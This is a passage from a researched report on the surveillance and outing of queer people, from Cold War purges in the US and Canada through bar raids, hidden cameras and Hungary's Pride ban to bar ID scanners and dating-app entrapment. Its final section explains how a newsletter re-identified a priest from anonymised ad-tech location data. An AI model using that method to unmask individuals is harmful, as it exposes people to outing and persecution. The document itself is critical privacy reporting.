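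### How one entry could follow a person

In 1943 Washington police arrested Carmel Offie for seeking sex with men in Lafayette Park. Offie later joined the CIA without reporting the arrest, and the FBI learned of it in 1950 while investigating someone else. McCarthy complained about the case in the Senate that April, and Wherry announced the same day that Offie no longer worked for the agency. *A History of LGBT Officers & the Central Intelligence Agency* (Ballard, Curlee and Johannessen, 2026) describes Offie as the first known CIA employee to lose a job solely because of sexual orientation.

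Offie then found work with the American Federation of Labor. The FBI put him under surveillance, authorised an illegal break-in at his home and, in December 1951, leaked the 1943 arrest. In January 1953, when he sought another federal job, the Bureau sent details of the arrest to the Civil Service Commission. The White House heard about the arrest from a congressional committee, and the job offer fell through. Within weeks Hoover had also told the under secretary of state, the attorney general and two of Eisenhower's senior aides. OutHistory's detailed chronology mentions no conviction.

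In March 1953 the same arrest appeared in a report on Charles Bohlen, whom Eisenhower had nominated as ambassador to Moscow. Hoover admitted that he had "no direct evidence" that Bohlen was homosexual but pointed to his friends, including Offie. The State Department had an index card that listed Bohlen as associating with "sexual perverts". One colleague thought he walked and talked like a homosexual and cited her reading in abnormal psychology. Hoover advised against the appointment. Eisenhower defended Bohlen, support that a clerk with the same card in his file would not have had, and the Senate confirmed him.

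Copying can also make weak evidence look stronger. Suppose a neighbour tells the FBI that a typist is a lesbian, and the FBI passes this on to the Army and the Civil Service Commission. Three years later a contractor asks the Army and the Commission about her, and both reply that they have unfavourable information. The contractor now seems to have two sources, but both are repeating what the same neighbour said. To correct the record, the typist would have to learn that it existed and find everyone who had a copy.

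### Florida's Johns Committee

Florida's legislature set up an investigative committee in 1956, at first to pursue civil rights activists. It became known as the Johns Committee after its chairman, state senator Charley Johns. In 1958 it began questioning students and staff at Florida's universities about homosexuality, before the legislature had specifically authorized this. That year Johns's son told him that "effeminate instructors had perverted the curriculum" at the University of Florida, and Johns illegally sent a covert investigator there.

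The committee is another case of function creep, since it used powers meant for one unpopular group against another. It also had a weaker excuse than the federal government, because few university teachers knew anything a foreign spy would want.

### Canada's index

Canada began vetting public servants after a royal commission on Soviet espionage in 1946. The next year, its cabinet approved the principle that any continuing doubt about a person's loyalty or reliability "must be resolved in favour of the state". The quotation appears in *Homosexuality and Canadian Internal Security* (1967), a secret paper by the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the national police force. Vetting at first concerned communists, then spread to "character weaknesses". The Canadian Encyclopedia's examples of these include gambling, adultery and heavy drinking. By the end of the 1950s, the police were concentrating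 on homosexuality.

Ordinary checks did not work well. Many of the homosexuals the police first identified had already passed thorough investigations, and heterosexual friends rarely knew anything. The police decided that homosexuals themselves were the best source of names, and often the only one, so they wanted to interview people in jobs without access to secrets and people outside government. Sex between men was a crime until 1969, so officers could also offer to drop charges in exchange for names.

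Each interview could lead to several more. The police also wanted to index staff in non-sensitive jobs because any of them might one day move to a sensitive one, and that reasoning could extend the index to almost anyone.

By December 1960 the police had identified about 460 public servants as "confirmed, alleged or suspected homosexuals", and about a third had resigned or lost their jobs. The wider index held some 9,000 names by 1969. Both figures come from the LGBT Purge Fund's *External Affairs and the Problem of Security Clearances* (2025), a set of government research notes. According to a press report in the LGBT Purge Fund's archive (2025), only about a third of the people in the files worked for the government, so roughly 6,000 people in the index did not.

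The total number of dismissals is uncertain. Kinsman (1995), in *"Character Weaknesses" and "Fruit Machines"*, writes that the civil service dismissed or transferred hundreds of men and women. "Fruit Machines" refers to research that the government funded in the hope of detecting homosexuals by scientific tests. Harold, as another clipping in the LGBT Purge Fund (2025) archive calls him, was forced out of the navy in the late 1950s and wrote that the experience had "destroyed the efforts of my life to date".

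Some officials tried to limit the searches. In September 1960 a small committee of senior officials concluded that investigations should concentrate on people whom foreign agents could exploit. It also wanted the government to tell the RCMP they need not report homosexuality to an employer when security was not involved. The RCMP commissioner, C.W. Harvison, replied that departments should keep receiving information about staff in sensitive areas "whether it is conclusive or inconclusive". The RCMP later said it was following the committee's conclusions until it got further instructions. The cabinet never approved clear terms, and the index kept growing.

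Refusing to talk did more to slow the police. The police sent government departments 85 adverse reports in 1961–62 but only 29 the next year, a drop they blamed on informers' "increasing reluctance to identify their homosexual friends and associates". Gay people had begun warning one another not to give names. The effect did not last, and the police sent 97 reports in 1965–66.

Canadians learned the details in 1992, when journalists obtained documents under the access to information law. Prime Minister Brian Mulroney condemned the purge but did not formally apologise. That October the military settled a lawsuit by Michelle Douglas, an officer it had discharged in 1989, and ended its ban on gay and lesbian members. Justin Trudeau apologised on behalf of the government on 28 November 2017, 58 years after the index began. The accompanying settlement was worth 145 million Canadian dollars, including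 110 million for individual compensation and legal fees and 15 million for reconciliation and memorials.

### Was blackmail a real danger?

The official argument was that a foreign agent could discover an employee's homosexuality and demand secrets in return for silence. Hoey's committee gave one named example, an Austrian intelligence chief it called "Captain Raedl". According to the senators, Russian agents trapped and blackmailed him before the First World War, and he killed himself shortly after it began. Alfred Redl actually died in May 1913, more than a year before the war, so the committee seems not to have checked its main example carefully.

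The U.S. Senate report also mentions, without details, attempts by Nazi and communist agents to blackmail American employees. It cites no American who gave up secrets this way, as Today in Civil Liberties History's *Senate Report* points out. The FBI witness it quotes said that Soviet agents looked for weaknesses of every kind, which could just as well mean debts or drinking.

The Canadian police had better evidence that blackmail was a real danger, at least for people posted to the Soviet bloc. Their 1967 paper describes how Soviet-bloc agents would stage a chance meeting with a foreign official, lead him to a room with a hidden camera and threaten to show the photographs to his superiors, friends and family. It mentions two Canadian government employees whom agents had compromised, and describes John Vassall, a British naval clerk who became a Soviet spy after such a trap.

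Blackmail of homosexual public servants for intelligence purposes seems to have been rare in Canada. Investigators had evidence of one attempt among the 460 public servants identified by 1960, about 150 of whom had lost or left their jobs. Kinsman found no case in which a foreign intelligence service had successfully blackmailed a homosexual Canadian.

Successful blackmail is hard to detect, so the true number of cases may not be zero. The dismissal policy made detection even harder because it discouraged officials from reporting attempts. An official who was shown compromising photographs would probably lose his career if he reported the approach.

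In 1958 the secretary of a Canadian government security committee suggested tactfully warning employees that they might become targets and promising them full cooperation if they reported an approach. The senior Security Panel rejected any change of policy in October 1959. Panel member Norman Robertson thought the paper under discussion "exaggerated the risk" and pointed out that a homosexual could also be very discreet. A new directive in 1963 partly relaxed the policy. Departments were to explain their doubts to employees where possible and to look for less sensitive posts before dismissing anyone.

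Ending the dismissals would not have completely removed the danger of blackmail, because blackmailers also threatened to tell a man's family, and he could still have gone to prison. But fear of dismissal was the part of the danger that governments could most easily have removed, and for a career diplomat it may have been the largest.

The policy also went well beyond what the blackmail argument could justify. A Hungarian defector quoted by the RCMP said Soviet officers also used photographs of diplomats with women, yet neither government tried to list every man who might cheat on his wife. The American ban covered jobs with no access to secrets. Senator Karl Mundt defended this by saying that a homosexual janitor might bring in someone who could become "chief of the division". Hoey's committee gave moral unsuitability as its first reason and security as its second, which probably reflects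 its priorities.

The files could themselves be used for blackmail. In June 1953 Washington police arrested the son of Senator Lester Hunt for soliciting an undercover officer. Republican senators threatened to publicise the arrest if Hunt ran for another term, and Hunt killed himself a year later. Poland's security service wanted to use the Operation Hyacinth files to apply the same kind of pressure.

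### After the bans

The Civil Service Commission stopped excluding gay people in 1975, but the intelligence agencies took longer. The CIA had asked about homosexuality in lie-detector tests since 1948, and in 1982 it fired an officer with outstanding reviews who had admitted during a test to being gay. In 1995 President Clinton barred agencies from denying security clearances because of sexual orientation. Ballard and colleagues, three former CIA officers, write that blackmail lost its force as more of their colleagues came out. They had campaigned for that change, so they are not neutral, but officers who are already out at work are hard to blackmail with the threat of telling their employer.

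Some of this has been reversed since 2025. Ballard and colleagues report that Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced the firing of 100 transgender intelligence officers for taking part in a group chat about transgender issues. The National Security Agency ran the chat and had officially approved it. They also report rumours that the CIA has compiled lists of people who belonged to its staff groups, including the LGBT network it banned in 2025. In an article for Seattle Opera (2026), Johnson mentions an FBI agent who lost his job for displaying a rainbow flag and asks whether another Lavender Scare is coming. Ballard and colleagues consider the situation grave for transgender officers but see no systematic purge of gay, lesbian and bisexual officers, and they know of nobody the CIA has recently interrogated about sexual orientation.

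## Surveillance of bars, parades and other meeting places

Many of the arrests in the government files began at places police already watched, such as parks, public toilets and bars. Police who know where queer people meet can treat anyone who turns up there as a suspect, without needing to know beforehand who is queer.

Suppose a town of 10,000 people has 500 queer residents and one gay bar. In a given month, 200 of the queer residents visit the bar, along with 100 of the other 9,500, who come with friends or like the music. A random customer that month has a 67% chance of being queer, compared with 5% for a random resident. If 80 of the queer customers and five of the others go every week, someone recorded there weekly has a 94% chance of being queer, so dated records reveal more than a single sighting. A list of that month's customers, if used to identify queer residents, would still wrongly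 include 100 people and miss 300 queer residents.

### Raids and liquor licences

American officials could also control bars through their liquor licences. According to KQED, men had been cruising the streets around San Francisco's Market Street for at least a decade when the city's first gay bars opened in 1933, at the end of Prohibition, and some of that activity moved indoors. The state could then punish a bar's owner for the people who drank there.

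California's liquor board suspended the licence of the Black Cat, a San Francisco bar, because gay people met there. In *Stoumen v. Reilly* (1951), the state's Supreme Court ruled that the board needed proof of illegal or immoral acts on the premises. In 1955 the legislature passed a law that let officials revoke the licence of any bar that was a "resort" for "sexual perverts". The court struck the law down in 1959 but left room for officials to act against public displays of affection. These rulings protected bars from losing a licence merely because of who their customers were, though the Black Cat still lost its licence in 1963. They also gave undercover agents a reason to sit in a bar all evening and note who danced with whom.

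New York's liquor authority treated gay customers as a sign that a bar was "disorderly". Many owners refused to serve them, and organised crime ran many of the bars that did. One of these was the Stonewall Inn, where customers fought back against a police raid in June 1969. During raids, police commonly lined up customers and checked their identification, so even customers who were let go had given the police a name.

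Newspapers often did the most lasting damage. In September 1961, San Francisco police raided the Tay-Bush Inn, an after-hours café, and arrested about 100 people. The press printed their names, addresses and occupations. Prosecutors later dropped nearly all the charges, but by then any employer or landlord could have read the list. A heterosexual customer had no easy way to correct the impression that they were gay, since the report of their arrest at the café was accurate.

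### The hidden camera in Mansfield, Ohio

In the summer of 1962, police in Mansfield, a small industrial city in Ohio, filmed men having sex in an underground public toilet in the central park. Their investigation followed the murder of two young girls in June. Police arrested an 18-year-old for the murders within hours, and nothing in their account connects him with the toilet. Some weeks later they arrested another young man for abusing a boy, and he told them that his sexual activity had begun in the toilet.

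Officers cut an opening in the door between the toilet and the furnace room. They fitted it with a paper towel dispenser and put a two-way mirror above the dispenser, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio in *Poore v. State of Ohio* (1965). A man drying his hands saw his reflection, while officers in the furnace room watched and filmed him through the glass. Police also repainted the walls and improved the lighting for the camera, according to Richland County History's *The Famous Underground Restroom in Central Park* (2019).

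In August police arrested 18 men for sodomy, which carried a sentence of one to 20 years. The filmmaker William E. Jones, who later exhibited the footage as *Tearoom*, has put the number of convictions at more than 30, so either police made more arrests later or one of the figures is wrong.

One of the accused, Ralph Poore, was not under suspicion before officers filmed him. He and another defendant, Newton Townsend, asked a federal court to take over their cases and keep the film out of evidence. The judge refused in April 1965, mainly because federal courts do not interfere in state trials that are under way. In June he also rejected their privacy argument, reasoning that the officers had not carried out a "search" under the Constitution because they had seen only what anyone walking into the toilet could have seen. He said the case differed from two 1962 California cases in which police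 had looked down into toilet stalls.

The judge's reasoning has a weakness, because the officers saw the sex only by hiding. The men would have noticed anyone who walked in, and the police's own film describes how they "listen for footsteps and watch the door".

The department made this film, a 14-minute narrated version of the footage, to teach other police forces the method. It alternates scenes from the toilet with booking photographs and the men's criminal records. Only four of the men had a record of assault or property crimes such as burglary, but the narrator presents "sex deviants" as likely child molesters and advises police to "know them and watch them". The police were using footage they had shot as evidence against particular men to argue for watching gay men in general.

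Later cameras did not need an officer to operate them. In 2001, police near East Liverpool, Ohio, hid video cameras in the light fixtures of a highway rest stop toilet. According to Resnick (2003), in *Ohio High Court Allows Toilet Camera Conviction to Stand*, the cameras ran eight hours a day for several months and taped every man who used the toilet. The state's Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal from a gay man convicted of public indecency. Police could record far more people than in 1962, but they still had to identify any stranger on the tapes.

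### Hungary's ban on Pride

If police have a database of photographs from identity documents, they can use face recognition to try to name almost any adult in a crowd.

In March 2025, Hungary's parliament, under Prime Minister Viktor Orbán, passed a law that let police ban Pride marches and use face recognition to identify people who attended anyway. It came into force on 15 April. According to ILGA-Europe's *Hungary Assembly Act Timeline* (2026), the ban relied on a 2021 law that restricted children's access to content about gender and sexuality. People who attended a banned march risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints, about 500 euros, and organisers risked up to a year in prison. The new law also extended police use of face recognition to all petty offences. Officers could send a photograph of a marcher to the state's forensic institute, which would compare it with photographs from identity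 documents.

Police applied the ban inconsistently at first. On 17 May they protected a small rainbow march. On 26 May they banned another because it was too similar to Pride, but the Supreme Court quashed that decision five days later. In June they banned the main Budapest march, planned for the 28th, but the mayor said it would go ahead, as eNCA's *Budapest mayor defies police ban on Pride march* reported. The city council declared the march a municipal event, hoping to exempt it from the assembly law. Police replied that it still needed permission, according to EDMO's *Budapest Pride freedom celebration or banned event* (2025).

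The march went ahead and was the largest Pride in Hungary's history. The Washington Blade puts attendance at more than 100,000, while PBS's *Tens of thousands march in the first Budapest Pride* quotes the organisers' estimate of over 350,000. Police announced in July that they would not take action against people who had attended. Prosecutors brought charges against the mayor and the organisers but dropped them in 2026.

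Reporters noticed new cameras on lamp posts along the route before the march, but there is no public evidence that police used face recognition to identify anyone who took part. Police may still have run searches. A fine based on a match would have created a case file that the marcher's lawyer could ask to see, but police fined nobody for attending, and a search that led to no fine might leave no public record.

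The threat of face recognition may still have kept some people away, despite the high turnout. A teacher who had not come out, for example, might have stayed at home, and no count of the crowd would include her. Many in the large crowd had come to protest against Orbán, which made each person's presence weaker evidence of their sexuality. They could still have been fined, because the law punished people for attending, whatever their sexuality.

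Orbán lost the April 2026 election. On 21 April the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the 2021 law breached EU law, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary top EU court rules anti-LGBT law unlawful* (2026). The court also found a breach of data protection law, according to ILGA-Europe's *Infringement ruling tests whether Magyar will Put pro-EU commitments into practice*, but it was judging the 2021 law, not the later power to use face recognition. Police authorised the Budapest march of 27 June 2026, although the ban was still law.

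On 13 October, Hungary's parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the 2021 law's restrictions on "portrayal" or "promotion" of sexual and gender diversity. Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026) mentions no change to the assembly law or to police use of face recognition. The Pride ban relied on those restrictions, so police probably have little left to enforce. But the power to use face recognition for petty offences did not depend on them, and unless parliament repeals it separately, a later government could use it against people at any other protest that police ban.

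Four rights groups have also taken cases about the 2025 law to the European Court of Human Rights, according to qlit.hu.

### How the EU's AI Act applies

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned police from using real-time face recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Even then, they need a national law that allows it and, except in emergencies, prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. Attending a banned march, for which the maximum penalty was a fine, fits none of the exceptions.

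"Real-time" covers identification without significant delay. If Hungarian police had photographed the march and searched for matches the following week, the ban would probably not have applied. The Act treats these later searches as "high-risk" and sets weaker conditions. Police must get authorisation within 48 hours of starting, except for a first attempt to identify a suspect from facts directly linked to the offence. They may not run untargeted searches that have no link to a criminal offence. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027.

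The exemption for first identifications could matter a great deal at a banned Pride march. Police could argue that everyone in a photograph of the march is a suspect, and that the photograph is the evidence linking them to the offence. A government can therefore create the link the Act requires by making attendance an offence. Lawyers could reply that a petty offence is not a "criminal offence" under the Act. EU data protection law also allows police to process biometric data only where strictly necessary, and a court might well decide that identifying peaceful marchers fails that test.

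A separate rule bans systems that use biometric data to infer a person's sexual orientation. It would not stop a face-recognition search at Pride, because the software only identifies people. It has no category for sexuality and would identify football fans at a stadium in the same way. But police know what kind of event Pride is, so they could still use the results to list people they believe to be queer.

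### PatronScan in the Castro

In June 2026, Gazetteer SF's *Why do these Castro gay bars have TSA-style face scanners* described a kiosk in use at the doors of Badlands, Toad Hall and The Mix, three bars in the Castro, San Francisco's best-known gay neighbourhood. The kiosk, a PatronScan Guard+ made by a Canadian company, scanned each customer's identity document and photographed their face. At The Mix, a bouncer told the reporter that the camera had already taken his picture and that there was a small notice about it on the kiosk.

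In *Let's Clear a Few Things Up*, PatronScan denies using face recognition in North America. The company says that door staff compare the photograph with the document by eye, and that it has never turned on its "facial comparison" feature for customers there, though it may use the feature in other countries. If this is true, some press coverage was wrong about the technology. But face recognition would have added little, because customers had just handed over a document with their names on it.

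The company says it collects the customer's name, date of birth and the ID's expiry date, plus gender and postal code if the ID shows them. It does not store customers' home addresses on behalf of bars. The records also include the dates and times of visits, according to *Why Are Gay Bars Building Databases of Their Patrons?* (Mullin, 2026), a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Bars can "flag" customers for bad behaviour, which keeps their records on file for longer.

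| Record | Longest time kept in California | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer with no flag | 21 days | The bar, and police on request |
| Flag for one bar or owner | 5 years | That bar or its owner's other bars |
| Flag shared on the network | 1 year | Any bar on the network that scans the same person's document |

These are the company's figures. The bouncer at The Mix said 30 days for most customers and no limit for those with a flag. PatronScan says bars cannot extend the 21 days, so he was probably mistaken, but customers who asked at the door would have got the wrong answer.

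To obtain records, police must show an open investigation with a case number. PatronScan says in its *SF Gate June 2026 Media Response* (2026) that each request must concern "a specific venue or person" within a set range of dates. That wording seems to allow a request for everyone who entered a gay bar on a particular night. A detective investigating an assault there could have a good reason to make such a request, and would then hold a list of the bar's customers. PatronScan's *San Francisco Standard June 2026 Media Response* (2026) shows that when a journalist asked the company to confirm that it did not require a warrant, it referred her to its privacy page. The company said in June that it had never received a request from the Department of Homeland Security or one about immigration enforcement.

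Brian Aranda, director of operations at Badlands and Toad Hall, said that security cameras had sometimes recorded an incident without staff knowing who was involved. PatronScan's entry records could help identify people who had assaulted someone or tampered with a drink. The Mix started using PatronScan after a customer whom staff had thrown out assaulted an employee, according to KTVU's *San Francisco Castro bars pause security technology after privacy backlash*. PatronScan argues that its network stops someone who has attacked people in one queer bar from entering another. A manager at The Mix told reporters that the bar had had no fights since it started using the system, but it is hard to know how much PatronScan contributed without figures from before, or from similar bars that don't use it.

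Badlands had first installed the scanner system at its Sacramento branch because the city required it for an entertainment permit, Aranda said in Gazetteer SF's *Members of the LGBTQ+ community have legitimate reasons to be sensitive*. Management found it useful and brought it to San Francisco, where it was voluntary. Sacramento News & Review's *Sacramento clubs are watching you* reported that the city had required scanners at 30 venues. The permit led a gay bar to record who its customers were, although Sacramento, unlike California's liquor officials in the 1950s, was not targeting gay bars.

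Mullin doubts that the system complies with Californian law, which lets businesses keep or use information from a scanned identity document only for limited purposes, such as checking age or preventing fraud. PatronScan says it complies. Mullin also cites a 2018 investigation by the state legislature, which found that the company had collected information on 561,087 customers in Sacramento in five months and kept it for at least 90 days. Bans lasted more than 19 years on average. The company says the average was misleading because it counted "lifetime" bans by single bars as 99 years, and it has since cut the maximum to five years. The present limits are much better for customers, but the company could change them again, within the law.

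Badlands and Toad Hall paused their use of PatronScan on 7 August 2026, after a petition by the campaign group Fight for the Future. Neither bar gave an end date, and Badlands kept the system in Sacramento and Portland. "It was never about determining who is gay," Aranda told Gazetteer SF. There is no reason to doubt him, but someone who obtained the records could still use them for that purpose.

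A week later The Mix turned off the camera but kept scanning documents, according to Fight for the Future (2026). This addressed the complaint about face scanning, but the bar still recorded customers' names, which someone would need to make a list of them. Badlands and Toad Hall stopped recording names but kept their ordinary security cameras. Someone with that footage and a face-recognition system could still identify the customers and would know they had been in a gay bar. Location data sold from phones can also show that someone was at a bar, without any camera.

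## Entrapment, outing and inference from contacts and online data

A camera or location record can show that someone was at a gay bar, but police and blackmailers have also used entrapment to get people to identify themselves. A decoy pretends to be interested in sex, and whatever the other person says or does in reply is used as evidence against them. Diaries, phones and lists of friends can then supply more names.

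### Decoys and blackmailers

By the early 1950s, American police had vice squads whose plain-clothes officers tried to get men to proposition them by flirting in bars or exposing themselves in public toilets. Harvard Law School's *Vice Age*, which describes research by the historian Anna Lvovsky, adds that judges often objected to these methods as immoral or a waste of police time.

One such case began at about midnight on a Friday in Franklin Park, Washington, when Frank Manthos, a plain-clothes officer, got talking to Kelly, a Public Health Service employee. They discussed plastics, the weather and how hard it was to get a drink at that hour. Manthos said that Kelly then invited him home for sex. Kelly said he had only offered a drink. A second officer was sitting on another bench but heard none of the conversation. Manthos arrested Kelly, and a court fined him $75. It was one of six similar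 arrests Manthos made in the park that night.

The D.C. Circuit overturned the conviction in *Kelly v. United States* (1952). The majority considered the likelihood of false accusations "enormous", because anyone who told a stranger the time could face this charge, and called the threat of such an accusation "the easiest of blackmail methods". They told trial courts to treat a single witness's word with great caution, to require some corroboration of the circumstances and to take evidence of good character seriously. The dissenting judge saw no need for special rules in a minor case when courts managed without them in much more serious ones.

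The advice on character helped men like Kelly, who had ten character witnesses, most of them colleagues, and said he had been on a date with a woman that evening. A man whose colleagues already suspected he was gay would have found it harder to get them to testify. Winning an appeal also didn't erase the arrest record, and since 1950 an arrest record had been enough to start a federal employee's dismissal.

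Police decoys needed to know how gay men met. *Understanding the Gay World*, an abstract of a paper by Lvovsky, describes how vice officers learned gay men's customs and used this knowledge in their campaigns, but often played it down in court. An officer who explained which look or question would draw a proposition might have seemed to admit inviting one.

In the 1960s, a nationwide gang used the same method for blackmail. According to Time's *Crime*, a decoy would pick up a man in a bar, have sex with him in a hotel room and take his credit cards and identification. Days or months later, other gang members posing as police officers would visit the man, tell him the decoy had named him after an arrest, and offer to keep the matter quiet for money.

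Time estimated that the gang took as much as $2 million from perhaps 1,000 victims. Slate's *The Chickens and the Bulls* (2012) puts the number in the thousands. One schoolteacher paid $120,000 over four years. When another man refused to pay, the gang told his wife. An army officer killed himself rather than give in. One of the accused, a former Chicago detective, had real police badges, but badges from toy shops worked just as well. A victim could hardly phone the police to check whether the men were officers, because he would have had to explain why they had come.

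Police still use decoys. In 2025 the New York news site The City reported that plain-clothes Amtrak police had arrested nearly 200 people within a few months in a men's toilet at Penn Station.

### The Post Office and Newton Arvin

The American Post Office could easily find out who received gay magazines. Around 1960, Postmaster General Arthur Summerfield announced that inspectors had uncovered a "vicious" pornography ring. According to The Daily Dot, this was a pen pal club of 750 gay men who subscribed to a muscle magazine.

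In 1960 Congress allowed the Post Office to inspect and seize mail that Summerfield considered obscene. Massachusetts made distributing such material a felony and created a special police unit led by Sergeant John Regan. From Wicked to Wedded's *The Scarlet Professor*, a local history based on Barry Werth's biography of the same name, describes what happened next in Northampton.

On 2 September 1960, after a tip from the Post Office, Regan's officers searched the home of Newton Arvin. Arvin taught at Smith College, a women's college in the town, and had won the National Book Award for a biography of Herman Melville. The officers found magazines with photographs of semi-nude men, some pornographic film and diaries going back to 1940. Arvin had marked each of his sexual encounters in the diaries with an X, according to Smith College's online exhibit *A is for Arvin*.

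Regan told the press that officers were studying the diaries and expected dozens of arrests around New England. They arrested seven men in all, including Arvin. The interrogation may have mattered more than the diaries, because Arvin named several friends under pressure, including two younger colleagues, Ned Spofford and Joel Dorius. Smith College concludes from the speed of Spofford's arrest that the police got his name from Arvin rather than from the diaries. Detectives in Cologne in the 1930s also got names by questioning men they had just arrested.

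The police went to Spofford's flat the same day, according to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth vs. Edward W. Spofford* (1962). They found the door open, went in without a warrant and were looking through envelopes from his closet when he came home. At the police station, officers showed him his photographs one by one. He said he had more, then went back with an officer and a postal inspector and handed them over.

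The police did get a warrant for Dorius's flat, but it covered almost anything "indecent, impure or obscene". The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth v. Dorius* (1963) lists what they took, including at least 152 magazines, two greeting cards, letters and a "faculty administration book".

The supposed pornography ring consisted of men who had shown one another their private collections. Arvin received a $1,000 fine and a suspended one-year sentence, and didn't appeal. Spofford and Dorius appealed, and the state's highest court cleared them in 1962 and 1963 because the searches had been illegal. The court also excluded the photographs Spofford had handed over himself, reasoning that he had not been free to refuse after an illegal search.

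By then all three men had lost their jobs. The college retired Arvin on half salary and decided in February 1961 not to reappoint the other two, without waiting for their appeals. Its president told a student that the college did not consider itself bound by the court's decision. Excluding illegally seized photographs from a trial couldn't stop an employer from acting on what the newspapers had already printed.

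Private individuals also used the mail to expose people. In 1987, somebody placed a fake personal advertisement and sent the replies to the neighbours and employers of the gay men who had answered it. A covering letter advised the recipients to "avoid this homosexual at all costs", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Letters Reveal Gay Men Who Answered Phony Ad*. A lawyer for two of the men suspected the same people of sending letters concerning 150 signatories of a petition against anti-gay activities at the University of Chicago. The scale of this outing was fairly small because somebody had to wait for each reply and post each letter.

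### Dating apps and seized phones

A fake profile on a dating app serves the same purpose as that advertisement but works much faster. Yazid, a 27-year-old gay man in Egypt, recognised one of the officers at a police station as the man he had met on Grindr, a dating app used mainly by gay and bisexual men. The officers beat him until he signed papers confessing to "practicing debauchery".

His account appears in Human Rights Watch's *All This Terror Because of a Photo* (2023), a study of Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Tunisia. Between February 2021 and January 2022, a researcher interviewed 90 LGBT people whom police or private individuals had targeted online: 45 gay men, 27 transgender women, 15 lesbians, two non-binary people and one bisexual person. The researcher also interviewed 30 activists, lawyers and other experts, and reviewed court files from 40 prosecutions.

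| Tactic | Cases | Countries | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrapment by security forces on Grindr or Facebook | 20 | Egypt, Iraq, Jordan | Arrest of 16 people |
| Extortion by private individuals | 17 | Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon | Six victims went to the authorities, who arrested all six |
| Online harassment, including outing | 26 | Jordan, Lebanon, Tunisia | Abuse offline in 17 cases |
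| Online death threats by armed groups | 32 | Iraq | Some people moved house or fled the country |

These figures don't show how common each tactic is. Local LGBT and digital rights groups found most of the interviewees, and everyone interviewed as an LGBT person had already been a target. The sample would therefore miss someone who had used Grindr in Cairo for years without trouble, or someone too frightened to speak to an activist. The study also excluded government spyware, so it shows what police could do by hand, using fake profiles and other people's phones.

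In all 45 arrests the study documents, security forces searched the person's phone, mostly by force or under threat of violence. Photographs, chats or even just having a dating app could serve as evidence. When officers found no evidence, some fabricated it. Former detainees said officers downloaded a dating app onto their phones, uploaded photographs and made up conversations. Amar, a transgender woman in Jordan, said that police sent one another messages from her phone and took screenshots of them. They also copied her contacts to entrap her friends, much as the Gestapo had used address books.

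Sixteen people in the entrapment cases were detained for between four days and three months before trial, then sentenced to between one month and two years. Appeal courts cleared 14 of them and shortened the sentences of the other two, but by then some had been tortured or sexually assaulted in custody. Another 22 people in the study were detained without ever being charged, one of them for 52 days.

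Extortion victims had little chance of help from the police. A Jordanian man called Yamen reported someone who was threatening to publish a compromising video of him. A court then sentenced Yamen himself to six months in prison for "promoting prostitution online", though an appeal court cut this to one month and a fine (Human Rights Watch, 2024). None of the six victims who went to the authorities knew of their extortionist being prosecuted. Blackmailers in Jordan could rely on their victims' fear of the real police, without having to impersonate officers as the blackmailers of the 1960s did.

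For *Digital Crime Scenes* (2022), the digital rights researcher Afsaneh Rigot read court case files and interviewed defence lawyers in Egypt, Lebanon and Tunisia. These sources are better than interviews with victims for showing which evidence prosecutors used, but they leave out people whom police beat or blackmailed and then released without charge.

According to Qantara's *Sentenced for a selfie*, Rigot found that Egyptian police set traps on dating apps, while police in Tunisia and Lebanon often added charges after searching the phone of someone they had already detained. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Crime Scenes* reports that a third of the Tunisian cases were opportunistic in this way. People who know this have good reason not to report a theft or an assault to the police.

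The evidence could be very weak. In a 2019 Tunisian case, police searched a man's phone and found only a few mild messages to other men, including "I like you" and "You are charming". The Daily Dot reports that he faced six months in jail under Article 230, the country's sodomy law. The messages might have suggested that he was attracted to men, but they did not show that he had committed the act the law forbids. Egyptian prosecutors have dealt with this problem by increasingly using telecommunications and cybercrime laws, which can punish the message itself and carry heavier sentences.

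The region's laws have partly worsened since these studies. Human Rights Watch counted Iraq among the countries without a law against same-sex relations, but in April 2024 Iraq's parliament passed one with prison terms of 10 to 15 years. A further study led by Rigot, published by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 (2024), covers honey traps, outing and extortion through apps, and also includes Algeria, Iran, Morocco and Sudan. Prosecutors outside the region use online evidence too, as they did against the nightclub staff in Orenburg.

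Grindr has offered users a disguised icon and a PIN lock. These help if a relative gets hold of the phone, but are much less useful against an officer who beats someone until they unlock the phone, or who installs the app himself. Social media companies have done less about outing. Everyone in the 2023 study who reported abusive posts said the platform had refused to remove them. In January 2024 Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) announced a campaign with four other groups to press Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to protect LGBT users in the region.

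People can be outed without police involvement. In April 2020, during Morocco's first Covid lockdown, people set up fake accounts on gay dating apps and spread users' photographs on social media. One student told Human Rights Watch that he had been sleeping in the street for the three days since his brother threw him out.

### From an app to a named priest

Dating apps can also expose people through advertising, even if nobody messages them. In July 2021 a Catholic newsletter, The Pillar, reported that a phone belonging to Jeffrey Burrill had used Grindr almost daily during parts of 2018, 2019 and 2020. Burrill, the general secretary of the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops, resigned as The Pillar was preparing to publish.

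An app that shows advertisements typically sells each space in an automatic auction that takes a fraction of a second. To help advertisers decide how much to bid, the app or its advertising partner sends out details such as the app's name, the phone's location and an advertising identifier that stays the same from one auction to the next. Many companies can receive these details, including those that lose the auction, and some have kept and resold them. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2022 that location data from Grindr users had been on sale since at least 2017, and that Grindr had cut off the flow of data two years before the report.

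The Pillar obtained records of this kind from a data vendor. The records contained no names, so The Pillar looked for a phone that regularly appeared at both the bishops' headquarters and the residence for their staff. It found one that had also been at meetings Burrill attended, at his family's lake house, near relatives' homes and at a flat in his home town where he was listed as a resident. Few people, if any, besides Burrill would have been to all those places. Once The Pillar had matched the phone to him, it could look up where else the phone had been, including gay bars.

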